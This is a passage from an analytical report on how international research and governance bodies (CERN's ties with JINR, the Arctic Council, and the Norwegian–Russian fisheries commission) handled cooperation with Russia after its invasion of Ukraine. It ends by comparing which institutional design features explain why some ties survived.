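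The agreement and the restrictions both stay in place until the council votes to change them. Those who want to expel JINR cannot get 16 votes, and nobody has persuaded the council to restore normal relations either.

Marsollier called the relationship "symbolic", according to Swissinfo, but for now it also has practical effects. According to Hryn'ova, who comes from Ukraine and works on ATLAS for the French research agency CNRS, CERN's records in November 2025 showed 244 people from JINR with access to CERN's sites, including family members, and another 80 with access only to its computing systems.

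Many physicists had hoped that JINR would offer a neutral affiliation to Russians who wanted to keep working at CERN. A scientist whose own institute had lost its agreement with CERN could take a second post in Dubna and return under JINR's name. CERN prevented this by admitting nobody new, and Russia also blocked it.

Several scientists told T-invariant that Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, had forbidden employees to look for such "loopholes" or take a JINR affiliation. The ban covers the Kurchatov Institute and its subordinate and affiliated institutes and universities, which employ most of Russia's specialists in CERN's fields. Kovalchuk called the break with CERN a "gift" because it would bring these specialists home, and described the JINR route as a Western scheme to exploit Russian science.

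Kovalchuk has taken a different position on ITER, announcing that Russians will fill management posts there. Russia is a full member of ITER, whereas at CERN its scientists would have returned as guests under another institution's name.

In September 2024, JINR's scientific council still hoped for "effective mutually beneficial cooperation" with CERN. It also welcomed an agreement with China's science ministry to begin eight joint projects.

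In June 2026, JINR was still participating under the 2022 restrictions, according to *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a CERN advice page for the institute's staff there. If the council wants to stop the next renewal, it has to give notice by the end of July 2029.

### The charge that JINR serves Russia's military

Ukrainian scientists object that JINR is international only in name and helps Russia's arms industry. Grynyov, who represented Ukraine at JINR for more than two decades, told *The Times* in June 2024 that cooperation with the institute gave Russian spies "a backdoor" to the latest science. CERN's convention rules out "work for military requirements", so if JINR does help the arms industry, working with it could conflict with the convention as well as damage CERN's reputation.

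Russia dominates the institute. JINR's budget in 2023 was close to $200 million, and Russia paid over 80 per cent of it, according to Hryn'ova. About 93 per cent of its roughly 5,000 staff are Russian citizens. In 70 years the institute has had only one director from outside Russia and the Soviet Union, a Hungarian who served from 1989 to 1991.

Dubna is also a centre of missile production. The Raduga design bureau, across the Volga from JINR, develops cruise missiles, and a plant in the city builds them. A Kh-101 missile designed by Raduga hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. Hryn'ova uses JINR's own research plans, brochures and news items to document links closer than a shared location, which alone would prove nothing about the institute.

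JINR's plans listed the missile plant in 2012 and Raduga in 2016 as participants in a computing and network support project. In 2014 the institute reported testing electronics for a particle detector in a beam at CERN and on a test stand at Raduga, where a military representative supervised. In 2021 JINR and Raduga launched a joint plan to build housing in the city.

The institute also helps train people for the arms industry. Its scientists teach at Dubna State University, which JINR's management helped found in 1994. In 2009 more than 30 per cent of the university's graduates went to firms around Dubna that Hryn'ova classes as part of the military-industrial complex, including 10 per cent to Raduga. JINR hired another 30 per cent.

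Some of JINR's technology has both civil and military uses. The institute has worked on a hydrogen-powered drone with a company from the AFK Sistema group, and on radiation detectors with an affiliate of Rostec, the state arms conglomerate. In 2008 it founded a company with Russia's security service, the FSB, to make detectors for explosives and drugs. At least 80 of the 212 Russian partners in its research plans are under sanctions. Ukraine has sanctioned 71 of them and the EU 20.

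Hryn'ova adds that JINR holds events at a resort it owns in Crimea and works with institutes that Russia controls in occupied parts of Ukraine. Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR in August 2025.

President Putin gave the critics another argument a week before CERN's vote. On 13 June 2024 he chaired a meeting on science policy at JINR, attended by Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, and afterwards said that joint work between science and industry was crucial to the country's security. T-invariant's sources believed that Kovalchuk had arranged the visit and wanted to keep JINR from becoming a way back into CERN. If they were right, he was working towards the same result as the Ukrainian delegation, though for opposite reasons.

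CERN has answered only in general terms. Marsollier told Swissinfo that all of CERN's research is peaceful, including its international collaborations, and that it had already severely restricted relations with JINR. He stressed that several countries run the institute together. László Lengyel, a Hungarian member of CERN's council, said his country voted to continue research that worked well, not for political reasons. JINR did not respond to Swissinfo's enquiries, but its charter allows its results to be used only for peaceful purposes.

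Some physicists defend the link for other reasons. Hannes Jung, who helped set up the Science4Peace forum, thinks it is a useful channel to keep open. Sasha Glazov, a physicist at DESY who grew up in Dubna, fears that young Russians who cannot work at CERN may turn to China or use their skills for the military.

Hryn'ova makes a strong case that JINR is part of a local economy that builds weapons, and the institute's charter does little to rebut it. The evidence that CERN's knowledge has ended up in a weapon is much weaker. She writes that JINR's scientists have access to technologies that "could be transferred" to military users, but she does not trace such a transfer. The closest case is the detector electronics of 2014. A particle-physics project used a missile maker's equipment, which does not show that the missile maker used CERN's technology.

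CERN's restrictions deal with only part of this risk. They keep out new people and new projects, but JINR scientists already at CERN can stay, and they have the most experience to take back to Dubna.

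## Two Arctic bodies: the Arctic Council and the Norwegian–Russian fisheries commission

CERN's member states could end their agreement with Russia in a vote that Russia had no part in. In the Arctic Council, Russia is one of eight equal members, and all eight must agree to every decision. The other seven could not remove Russia, so in March 2022 they stopped taking part. They have since resumed much of the work, though still not in person. Norway, one of the seven, continued to agree fishing quotas with Russia every year.

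### A forum without a treaty

Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States set up the Arctic Council in 1996 through the Ottawa Declaration. This is a political declaration, not a treaty, so members have no legal duty to attend meetings or carry out projects. The declaration allows the Council to take up any common Arctic issue except military security.

Six organisations of Arctic Indigenous peoples also belong to the Council as Permanent Participants. They help shape its discussions and projects, but only the eight states can block a decision. Another 13 states and 25 organisations have observer status, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Arctic Council*.

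The Council works at three levels. Ministers usually meet every other year to approve work plans and projects. Between meetings, diplomats known as Senior Arctic Officials oversee the work. Six working groups of experts do the science and most of the Council's other work. They monitor pollution and climate, conserve wildlife, protect the sea, prepare for emergencies, clean up contaminants and promote sustainable development. The chair passes to another state every two years, and a secretariat in Tromsø, Norway, supports the chair.

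Balton and Haig (2026), in *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*, credit the Council with more than 130 projects and single out a 2004 assessment that drew the world's attention to how fast the Arctic was warming. Its eight member states also used the Council to negotiate three binding agreements, on search and rescue, oil spills and scientific cooperation.

### What consensus protects

Because the Arctic Council decides by consensus, it could expel Russia only if Russia agreed. This protects Russia's seat about as well as the ITER treaty protects its membership in that project.

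However, the consensus rule did nothing to keep the other states participating. A state can stay away without breaking a treaty, and its absence halts the Council because decisions require the consensus of all eight members.

Russia chaired the Arctic Council when it invaded Ukraine and was due to do so until May 2023, so taking part as usual would have meant working under Russian leadership. On 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion, the other seven member states jointly announced that they were pausing their participation "pending consideration of the necessary modalities" for continuing the Council's work.

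The seven stayed in the Council and did not set up another one or try to dissolve it. Russia kept its membership and the chair. The pause was easier to undo than CERN's restrictions on JINR because each of the seven had made its own decision to stay away, so they could return without asking Russia or winning a vote.

### Restarting in stages

In June 2022 the seven Arctic Council members other than Russia resumed work on projects that did not directly involve Russia, roughly 60 per cent of the Council's projects. They needed no new decision from the full Council, because all eight members had approved those projects before the war. The work was still harder, since Russia is the largest country in the region.

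The transfer of the chair from Russia to Norway, the next state in the rotation, removed another obstacle in May 2023. According to Balton and Haig, Norway prepared the handover through sensitive private talks with Russia. Ministers did not attend the handover meeting, which senior officials held online and Russia formally hosted from the Siberian town of Salekhard. Norway's main aim as chair was to keep all eight states in the Council, and the other six could now pursue that aim without working under a Russian chair.

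Norway then negotiated separately with Russia and with the other members over how the working groups could include Russians again. Guidelines issued in September 2023 let the groups do business in writing. In February 2024 the Council announced that they could also meet online, so experts from all eight countries could talk through the Council for the first time in two years. This step was easier because the pandemic had forced the Council to learn to meet online in 2020.

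When Denmark took over as chair of the Arctic Council on 12 May 2025, the members approved work plans for 2025 to 2027 containing 41 projects, the first new ones since the invasion. Unlike the restart of June 2022, this required the consent of all eight members, including Russia. At the same meeting, the United States caused difficulties by objecting to any direct mention of "climate change" in the final document. The consensus rule lets any member cause such difficulties on any issue.

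Several features of the Council helped it restart. Many of its approved projects did not need Russia. The chair passed on a known date to a country that both sides could work with. The working groups could meet without ministers, which let the seven governments separate expert contact from political contact.

Balton and Haig point to another useful practice, which they call tacit approval. A working group circulates a draft report with a deadline and treats it as final if nobody objects in time. A government can then let the work go ahead without publicly endorsing a document it shares with Russia.

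### What remains barred

By 2026 the Council had recovered part of its expert work and almost none of its diplomacy.

| Level | Before the invasion | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Met about every two years | No meetings |
| Senior Arctic Officials | Met two or three times a year | No formal meetings in person; met online for the handovers in 2023 and 2025 |
| Working groups | Met in person | Work online and in writing |
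| Observers | Took an active part in working-group meetings | Limited role online |

The ban on meeting in person slows the working groups. The members' time zones stretch most of the way around the world, so an online meeting of more than a few hours runs into the night for some of them. Remote communities often have poor internet connections. Officials in the working groups told Balton and Haig that progress was inconsistent and often slow.

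The seven governments have argued that relaxing the rules further would be a concession to Russia and make relations look normal while the war continues. Balton and Haig object that the same governments already meet Russian officials elsewhere. Delegates from all ten parties to a treaty on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, including Russia, have met in person every year since it came into force in 2021. Balton and Haig favour at least one in-person meeting of each working group while Denmark chairs the Council, partly because climate science needs Russian data.

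The comparison shows that visas and travel are not the real obstacle, but it does not prove that the governments are inconsistent. A meeting about fish stocks attracts little notice, while the Arctic Council is the region's main political forum, and Russia could present a full return to it as the end of its isolation.

Russia has also limited its cooperation. It stopped paying its modest share of the secretariat's costs in 2022. In 2025 it blocked a search-and-rescue workshop that the Netherlands, an observer, had offered to host and that other members supported. Russia has indicated that it will stay only as long as it considers the Council constructive.

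In late 2026, Russia publicly supported returning the Council to full operation. Its foreign ministry called this important in October, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. A ministry official, Vladislav Maslennikov, denied that Russia was looking for a substitute, according to Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026).

Few people expect that soon. When the Council turned 30 in September, the Russian newspaper Kommersant said its once busy work was largely frozen and blamed the seven Western members for refusing to cooperate with Russia. On 5 December Irina Strelnikova, who heads an Arctic research centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, told Sputnik's Chinese service that substantive dialogue was almost impossible to restart in the short term. She also said Russia was not to blame, although the other members paused cooperation because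 Russia had invaded Ukraine.

### Russia's exit from the Barents Euro-Arctic Council

Russia did leave a smaller body with a similar purpose, the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, which was founded in 1993 for cooperation among Russia, the Nordic countries and the European Commission in the far north of Europe. The Nordic states and the EU suspended cooperation with Russia there in March 2022, as Ivanova (2022) reported in the Russian trade journal Внешнеэкономические связи. Russia withdrew in September 2023, the same month that Russian experts returned to the Arctic Council's working groups under Norway's guidelines.

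The Arctic Council and the Barents council both stopped working with Russia within about two weeks of the invasion, so the initial halt does not explain why Russia left only the Barents council. The order of the chairs probably matters more. Russia had to give up the Arctic Council chair, but it was due to take over the Barents chair from Finland in October 2023, which would have required Finland and its partners to accept Russian leadership during the war. The Russian foreign ministry complained that Finland had not confirmed the handover.

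Russia also had less to lose by leaving, because it still belonged to the Arctic Council, which covers the whole region and includes the United States and Canada. The Nordic countries had many other ways to work with each other. Balton and Haig see the withdrawal as a warning not to take Russia's membership in the Arctic Council for granted.

### One cod stock in two countries' waters

Norway and Russia share the world's largest cod stock. Young Northeast Arctic cod grow up in Russian waters in the eastern Barents Sea, then move west as they mature and spawn in Norwegian waters. Brown (2026), in *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks*, values the fishery at nearly $3 billion a year.

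The Joint Norwegian–Russian Fisheries Commission has set quotas for these fish since 1976, under two agreements Norway made with the Soviet Union in 1975 and 1976. It also manages haddock, capelin, Greenland halibut and beaked redfish as joint stocks. Each year it sets the total allowed catch for each species. It reserves 14 per cent of the cod for third countries, including Iceland and the EU's members. The two countries agreed at the start to split cod and haddock equally and to let each other's vessels fish in their zones.

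That access matters most to Russia, because the largest fish live on the Norwegian side. It also protects the stock, since Russian trawlers that can catch big cod in Norwegian waters have less reason to catch small ones at home before they can grow and spawn.

Each country can therefore do the other serious harm. Jørgensen (2026) borrows the phrase "balance of terror" for this in *Det norsk-russiske fiskerisamarbeidet*, an analysis from Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute. If cooperation broke down, Russia would expect its whole fleet to lose access to Norway's economic zone, and Norway would have to fear that Russia would fish young cod much more heavily. Ilya Shestakov, the head of Russia's fisheries agency, similarly warned in June 2026 that separate national limits on a single stock could lead to overfishing, according to Interfax's *Rosrybolovstvo hopes to maintain fisheries agreements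 with Norway in 2027* (2026).

This is mutual dependence, as on the space station, but it acts more slowly, since overfishing might take several years to ruin a stock.

The commission also works to an annual deadline, because each quota covers one calendar year and, unlike CERN's agreement with JINR, lapses if nobody acts. If the two countries fail to agree by the end of December, the new year begins without a common limit. Every annual negotiation since 1976 has ended in an agreement, even though either country could end joint quotas by refusing to sign. The two countries came close to failing in 1999, when the cod stock was shrinking and influential Russian shipowners wanted to keep quotas high.

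### Norway's exception for fish

After the invasion, Norway froze its institutional cooperation with Russia but exempted a few areas it considered critically important, including fisheries. Jørgensen found that few Norwegians objected, because a break could badly damage the fish stocks. Norway also had money at stake, since the agreement with Russia accounts for about half the income it secures through its annual fisheries agreements with its neighbours.

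To protect the commission, Norway exempted fishing vessels when it adopted the EU's port ban on Russian ships in spring 2022. Critics argued that landing fish in Norwegian ports had nothing to do with managing the stock, and they also worried about spying.

That autumn Norway limited Russian fishing vessels to three northern ports, Tromsø, Kirkenes and Båtsfjord. It later restricted how often they could call and how long they could stay. Russia had added a note to the 2022 protocol, which records the commission's agreements, reserving the right to suspend the protocol if Norway restricted port access any further, but it never did. The restrictions probably had little effect on Russia's fleet, because those three ports had previously handled more than 90 per cent of the Russian-caught fish landed in Norway.

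However, the commission's meetings, which had moved online during the pandemic, stayed online because it had become politically almost impossible for Norway to receive a Russian delegation or send its own to Russia. The commission's permanent committee on management and enforcement met only once between the end of 2021 and early 2026.

### Quota advice without ICES

Before the war, the commission took its scientific advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental organisation that assesses fish stocks across the North Atlantic. Russian and Norwegian scientists contributed to these assessments. ICES also checked whether the commission's quota-setting rules were cautious enough. In 2022 ICES suspended Russian scientists from its activities. An assessment of Barents Sea cod without them would have covered only part of the fish's range, and Russia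 would have had little reason to accept it.

Norway and Russia therefore set up their own group that spring, with scientists from the Norwegian Institute of Marine Research and its Russian counterpart, VNIRO. Each year the group assesses the shared stocks using ICES's methods and models, then recommends a quota. It built on cooperation between Norwegian and Russian marine scientists that began in the 1960s.

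The new group replaced the expertise of ICES but not its independence. ICES could give advice that neither Oslo nor Moscow controlled, whereas the new group's scientists work for the two governments that set the quotas. This is unlikely to change soon, because Russia left ICES for good in 2024.

The risk became visible in July 2025. The group officially advised cutting the cod quota by 21 per cent. Russia's fisheries agency publicised an alternative calculation by the group's Russian members, which used a different rule and gave a cut of only 7 per cent. The commission settled on a 16 per cent cut, closer to the official figure.

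The table below compares the group's advice with the commission's decisions on cod, using figures from Jørgensen and recent reports on the agreement for 2027.

| Quota for | Joint scientific advice | What the commission agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cut of about 20 per cent | Cut of 20 per cent |
| 2024 | Cut of about 20 per cent | Cut of 20 per cent |
| 2025 | Cut of 31 per cent | Cut of 25 per cent |
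| 2026 | Cut of 21 per cent | Cut of 16 per cent |
| 2027 | Somewhat below the agreed quota | Rise of 14 per cent |

Although Norway and Russia are on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, they agreed to cut one of their most valuable catches four years in a row. They also set the quota above the scientific advice three consecutive times. The loss of ICES does not fully explain this, because the commission had already begun to depart from its own rules before the war, when the stock started shrinking. Small quotas hurt fishing companies, so governments are tempted to raise them, whoever gives the advice.

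### Sanctions on two fishing companies

The most serious threat to the commission came from sanctions. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned Norebo, Russia's largest fishing company, and a smaller one, Murman Seafood, over alleged surveillance of undersea infrastructure for the Russian state. Both deny it. According to Russian sources, the two account for 40 to 50 per cent of Russia's Barents Sea cod catch.

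Norway followed the EU on 7 July, barring the companies' vessels from its ports and territorial waters. It would not renew their licences to fish in its economic zone, but those already licensed could fish until the end of the year. Russia's foreign ministry called this a gross breach of the fisheries agreements. Shestakov said the two countries might have to manage the stocks separately.

The commission held an emergency session in late August at Russia's request. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Russia used the session to repeat its threat to retaliate against Norwegian vessels. Afterwards, Shestakov publicly gave Norway a month to reconsider. If it did not, Russia would close its zone to Norwegian boats and fish in the open part of the Barents Sea according to its own interests.

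The session's protocol, published only in December, was much milder. Russia reserved the right to take countermeasures and to suspend its participation in the commission's working bodies until Norway lifted the sanctions. Jørgensen found no mention of a one-month deadline in the protocol, and the deadline passed without comment from Shestakov.

The regular talks began online on 8 December, unusually late, and ten days later the two countries had an agreement for 2026. Norway had kept its sanctions, and Russia had dropped its public threats. The cod quota fell to 285,000 tonnes, the lowest since 1991, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Industry, Commerce and Fisheries' *Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Agreement for 2026* (2025). The common rules on mesh size and minimum fish size remained, although Russia's agriculture ministry had proposed in August to loosen them.

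Russia had several reasons to give way. A break would have shut its entire fleet out of Norway's zone, not just the vessels of two companies. Those two companies could still fish for cod around Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago where Norway administers a separate fisheries zone. Russia's fishing industry had asked for diplomacy throughout, and some of its members warned against copying Norway's measures. The state also relies on the industry for growing tax revenue.

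Jørgensen adds a political motive. On managing the fish stocks, Russia regards Norway, a NATO member, as something close to an ally. In 2021 the EU criticised the commission's decisions and argued for a say in managing the stocks, which both countries rejected. After the 2025 talks, Shestakov presented the agreement as a victory over an EU that wanted to wreck it.

### Experts and governments

The commission operates at a low political level. Shestakov, an agency head, led the Russian delegation in December 2025. The agenda, *DAGSORDEN FOR 56. SESJON I DEN BLANDEDE NORSK-RUSSISKE FISKERIKOMMISJON* (2025), was mostly technical and included licences, satellite tracking of vessels, and procedures for closing and reopening fishing grounds. Since the 1990s the commission has also given its hardest technical problems to working bodies, which prepare solutions for the annual session.

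The Arctic Council and the fisheries commission both separate officials from experts. In the Arctic Council, expert contact recovered while the diplomats stayed apart, but in the fisheries commission, the heads of delegation kept making agreements while Russia pulled out of some of the expert work. For instance, Russia suspended its participation in a group that pools information to detect overfishing. Jørgensen suspects that Russia used the dispute to leave bodies that it considered unimportant or that gave Norway too close a view of the Russian fleet.

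A separate technical level lets two governments keep cooperating when they do not want to be seen together, but either government can still halt or limit its experts' work. In March 2022 the seven Arctic states other than Russia stopped all Arctic Council activity, including the working groups, and in 2025 Russia chose which fisheries groups its officials would attend.

### The agreement for 2027

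In October 2026 the commission met in person for the first time since 2019. The session was in Istanbul, which meant that neither side had to host the other. Geir Hønneland, who has studied the commission for decades, had worried about what would happen once experienced members retired and people who had never met took over.

The two countries raised the cod quota for 2027 to 325,000 tonnes, the first increase in six years. They also raised the haddock quota by 18 per cent to about 180,000 tonnes and the Greenland halibut quota by 11 per cent to 21,000, but cut the beaked redfish quota by 3 per cent (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). Fishing for capelin, which cod eat, remained closed. The cod quota is still less than a third of the million tonnes allowed in 2013, and the spawning stock remains below the level that scientists consider safe.

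Russia also returned to most of the expert work. Hønneland (2026) reports in *Norwegian–Russian Fisheries Cooperation Back on Its Feet* that the session set up working groups on research and enforcement, but Russia refused one on statistics. Because the countries still exchange catch figures, he wonders whether Russia refused simply as a way to keep punishing Norway. Sedova (2026) reports in *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год* that the commission also approved a joint research programme for 2027.

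The sanctions are still in place. Norway's fisheries minister, Marianne Sivertsen Næss, said they had again affected the talks, according to *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027* (Bye, 2026). Norebo and nine of its subsidiaries had meanwhile sued Norway, arguing that the fisheries agreement entitled them to licences and that sanctions should not apply beyond Norway's territorial waters.

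The Oslo District Court rejected both arguments on 17 November 2026. It held that the agreement does not "preclude the application of sanctions", according to *Vitaly Orlov’s fishing conglomerate loses lawsuit against Norway* (Nilsen, 2026). Norway can therefore keep the agreement with Russia while shutting out particular Russian companies, unless a higher court disagrees.

Further disputes could follow. Many in the Russian industry expect the EU to sanction more of the fleet, and each new listing that Norway adopts would reduce what Russia gains from the arrangement. Jørgensen thinks it would take a great deal for Russia to walk out, but sees a considerable risk that the two countries will keep agreeing quotas every year while doing less and less of the joint work behind them.

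## Which features explain the outcomes

Norway stopped working with Russia in the Arctic Council but kept setting cod quotas with it, so a government's view of the war cannot by itself explain which ties survived. The table below compares eight cases on seven design features. "Not at issue" means the feature played no visible part.

| Case and outcome | Can one side stop the work alone? | Can the others expel Russia? | Default at expiry | What ending it takes | How replaceable is Russia? | Sanctions exemption | Separate technical level |
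|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station (continued) | Yes, but not safely | No | No end date | Each state may leave on a year's notice | Hard to replace | Yes | Yes |
| Mars rover (ended) | Yes | Two partners only | Not at issue | Either agency's decision | Slow and costly to replace | Possible | No |
| ITER (continued) | Only its own share | No | Ends in 2042 unless all agree to extend | All seven parties | Some parts hard to replace | Yes | Yes |
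| FAIR (membership kept, work stopped) | Yes | No legal grounds at present | Not at issue | Not at issue | Other suppliers available | Unclear | No |
| CERN and Russia (ended) | Yes | Not a member | Renews | 16 of 23 votes; 17 reported | Replaceable with time | None reported | Yes |
| CERN and JINR (continued under limits) | Yes | Not a member | Renews | 16 of 23 votes; 13 reported | Replaceable with time | None reported | Yes |
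| Arctic Council (partly resumed) | Yes, by staying away | Only with Russia's consent | No end date | All eight members | Partly | Not at issue | Yes |
| Fisheries commission (continued) | Yes | Two members only | Quotas lapse each December | Either country's refusal | Irreplaceable | Yes | Yes |

One side could stop the work in nearly every case, including those that continued. Four pairs of cases help explain why some partners chose not to, because the two cases in each pair are alike in many ways and differ mainly in one.

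### The space station and the Mars rover

ESA suspended the ExoMars rover mission but kept working on the International Space Station. Both projects needed Russia, but only a halt to work on the station would have put people at immediate risk.

This suggests that needing a partner protects cooperation best when stopping would be immediately dangerous. The station's founders deliberately made it hard for the partners to separate. The 1998 agreement, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, commits them to building an "integrated" station, which is harder to split than two self-sufficient halves would have been.

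EU sanctions left some room for both projects. The rules (European Union, 2022) allowed export licences for intergovernmental space programmes and exempted companies active in space and nuclear energy from a measure against Russian arms manufacturers.

But the rover still had to travel to a Russian launch site, whereas the station was already in orbit. ESA also could not have shut down the station alone, because the United States led the partnership. Either difference could explain part of the result. ESA also continued to receive data from its Mars orbiter through Russian ground stations, although stopping would have endangered nobody, so danger was not the only reason space projects continued.

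### ITER and FAIR

Neither ITER nor FAIR could expel Russia, but only ITER kept using Russian factories. FAIR could buy its parts elsewhere, while ITER could not quickly replace some Russian parts.

One of those parts was a ring-shaped magnet coil that took more than eight years to make. It was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, but sanctions barred Russian ships from European ports and delayed it until that autumn, according to Euronews (2022). ITER waited for the coil, and Leonid Khimchenko, a senior scientist at the ITER centre, said the reactor would not work without it.

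The delay also shows the limits of a sanctions exemption. The rules allowed the work, as Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war* indicates, but the 200-tonne coil still needed a ship that could dock.

ITER signed a new cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in June 2026, more than three years after the coil was shipped. If replaceability explained everything, ITER's contacts with Russia should have declined as Russian parts arrived. Other differences between the projects, such as ITER's wider membership and clearer sanctions exemption, may therefore matter as much as replaceability.

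### CERN's agreements with Russia and JINR

This is the closest match of the four. The same council voted on both agreements, about six months apart. Both renewed by default, which CERN (2023) describes as normal for its cooperation agreements. The council had also placed similar restrictions on both partners in March 2022.

The reported votes for ending the two agreements differed by only four, but one reached the threshold of 16 and the other did not. As a result, scientists at Russian institutes had to stop, while those from JINR who were already involved could continue. Scientists could not take part without an agreement, so the working collaboration could survive here only if the formal one did.

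The threshold explains why 13 votes were too few, but not why JINR received more sympathy than Russia. Besides JINR's legal status and its ties to several CERN members, its work with CERN since 1957 may have helped. Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, pointed out this long history after the vote. The order of the votes may have mattered too. By June 2024, governments that wanted CERN to take a stand against the invasion had already ended Russia's agreement, and some may have felt this was enough.

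### The Arctic Council and the fisheries commission

Norway belongs to both the Arctic Council and the fisheries commission, and Russia has an equal say in each. The main difference is that halting the fisheries commission would have put a valuable shared fish stock at risk, while most of the Arctic Council's reports and projects could wait.

CERN's agreement with JINR survived because it renewed by default, but the commission's cod quotas have survived even though they lapse unless renewed. Automatic expiry can push partners into a deal if both would suffer without one, but it also lets a partner that would lose little leave easily.

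The two bodies differ in other ways. Two countries can settle a quota more quietly than eight can hold a ministerial meeting. Russia was also chairing the Arctic Council when it invaded Ukraine, which made it harder for the other members to keep taking part.

### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature is necessary for survival if no case survived without it, and sufficient if every case that had it survived. One counterexample refutes either claim, so even eight cases can rule out some explanations. The table below lists a counterexample wherever there is one.

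| Feature | Necessary for formal survival? | Sufficient for formal survival? | Necessary for working survival? | Sufficient for working survival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side can stop the work alone | No: fisheries commission | Untested | No: fisheries commission | Untested |
| No power to expel | No: CERN and JINR | Only against removal by others | No: CERN and JINR | No: FAIR |
| Renewal by default | No: fisheries commission | No: CERN and Russia | No: fisheries commission | No: CERN and Russia |
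| Many votes needed to end it | No: fisheries commission | No: CERN and Russia | No: fisheries commission | No: CERN and Russia |
| Russia hard to replace | No: FAIR | No: Mars rover | Probably not: CERN and JINR | No: Mars rover |
| Sanctions exemption | No: CERN and JINR | Probably not: Mars rover | Only for restricted goods and payments | Probably not: Mars rover |
| Separate technical level | No: FAIR | No: CERN and Russia | No counterexample | No: CERN and Russia |

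The lack of a power to expel members comes closest to guaranteeing formal survival. This is partly true by definition, since members cannot use a power they don't have. But the lack of this power also had some effect, because the other members would have had to leave and set up a new body to exclude Russia, and none did. A member can still choose to leave, as Russia did with the Barents Euro-Arctic Council.

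Whether joint work continued seems to depend on a combination of features. The space station, ITER and the fisheries commission kept the most work going. In each case, Russia was hard to replace, some form of sanctions exemption existed, and technical staff could deal with each other while their governments quarrelled. None of the other five cases clearly had all three features.

Three cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most. Governments may also write exemptions for projects they have already decided to keep, so that the exemption results from the decision rather than causing it. Norway's port exemption for fishing vessels looks like an example. The EU's exemption for civil nuclear research may be another, because the EU adopted it on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion. The EU's earlier rules covered only narrower matters, such as the maintenance and safety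 of existing civil nuclear facilities.

### Research on exits and the end of organisations

Political scientists have tested similar ideas on much larger samples, though the research is fairly young. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni observes in *What kills international organisations?* that scholars have explained how governments create and design international organisations but have made surprisingly little effort to study how they end.

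A founding treaty does not guarantee that an organisation will last. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a widely used dataset in which 200 of the 534 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, more than a third, have ended. It also mentions research on "zombie" organisations, which exist in law but do little. The European XFEL is still a busy laboratory, but its working link to one large shareholder has almost disappeared, and a count of dead or inactive organisations would miss that loss.

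*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined 532 organisations and found no general tendency for withdrawals to end them, although the departure of a founding member can hasten an organisation's end. Russia is a founding member of ITER, so its exit might be riskier than an average withdrawal, even apart from the loss of the parts it supplies.

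The same two researchers later compiled 488 exits since 1914. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes exits as typically strategic and costly, and often temporary. States often leave to press for changes in the institution.

Some of Russia's behaviour fits this account. It tied normal relations on the space station to the lifting of sanctions, and it threatened the fisheries agreement while demanding that Norway reverse its measures. It stayed in both without getting what it had asked for. It did leave other bodies after the invasion, and *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) lists those departures among the prominent recent examples of withdrawal. It is too soon to know whether they will be temporary.

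According to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016), a party that is allowed to withdraw from a treaty must by default give twelve months' notice. Huysmans and Crombez cite Koremenos, who found that more than half of the agreements in her sample set a different notice period.

Notice periods also vary among the Russian cases. The space station agreement requires at least a year's notice, and CERN's agreements require six months. ITER's notice period is effectively between one and two years, and no member could leave during the first decade. Length of notice does not explain the outcomes by itself, because Russia and JINR had the same six months at CERN but different outcomes.

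If a treaty gives a party no right to withdraw, that party may try to argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows for this, but Huysmans and Crombez note that legal scholars disagree about whether the argument is valid and when it applies. Euratom, ITER's European member and host, has no right to withdraw, although the other members do. To leave, it would have to rely on a contested argument of this kind or persuade all the parties, including Russia, to agree.

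Large samples also have a weakness, because governments choose exit rules with future trouble in mind. An agreement that is easy to leave may break up because its members never trusted each other, rather than because leaving was easy. The Russian cases reduce this problem because one shock hit many agreements at once, and most of their rules were already in place.

### Rival explanations

Heavy past spending may have kept some partners in joint projects, as with NASA and the space station, but it didn't keep all of them. ESA gave up joint work on a Mars mission that was ready to fly, and a German institute gave up joint work on an X-ray telescope that was already operating in space. Past spending probably has more influence if the rules attach a future cost to leaving, as ITER's do.

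The host country's politics explain the German cases better. FAIR, the European XFEL and the team behind eROSITA are all in Germany, and all three stopped most of their joint work with Russia. ITER, in France, did not. Host-country politics is therefore a serious alternative to replaceability in explaining why ITER and FAIR differed, and those two cases alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

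National politics explain the outcomes less well elsewhere. CERN's two host countries, France and Switzerland, split over Russia's agreement, according to The Geneva Observer. Germany had quickly frozen its own research ties with Russia, but its abstention helped block the first attempt to end JINR's agreement with CERN, T-invariant (2024) reported.

How much each side valued a project's results may explain some of the outcomes, but not all of them. It fits the survival of cooperation on cod, but not the end of cooperation on the Mars rover. ESA's member states wanted the rover enough to spend hundreds of millions of euros on flying it without Russia. A government that wants a result can still drop its partner if someone else can supply the partner's share at a bearable price, so replaceability matters too. This explanation is also hard to test, because the best evidence of what a government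 values is often which projects it kept.

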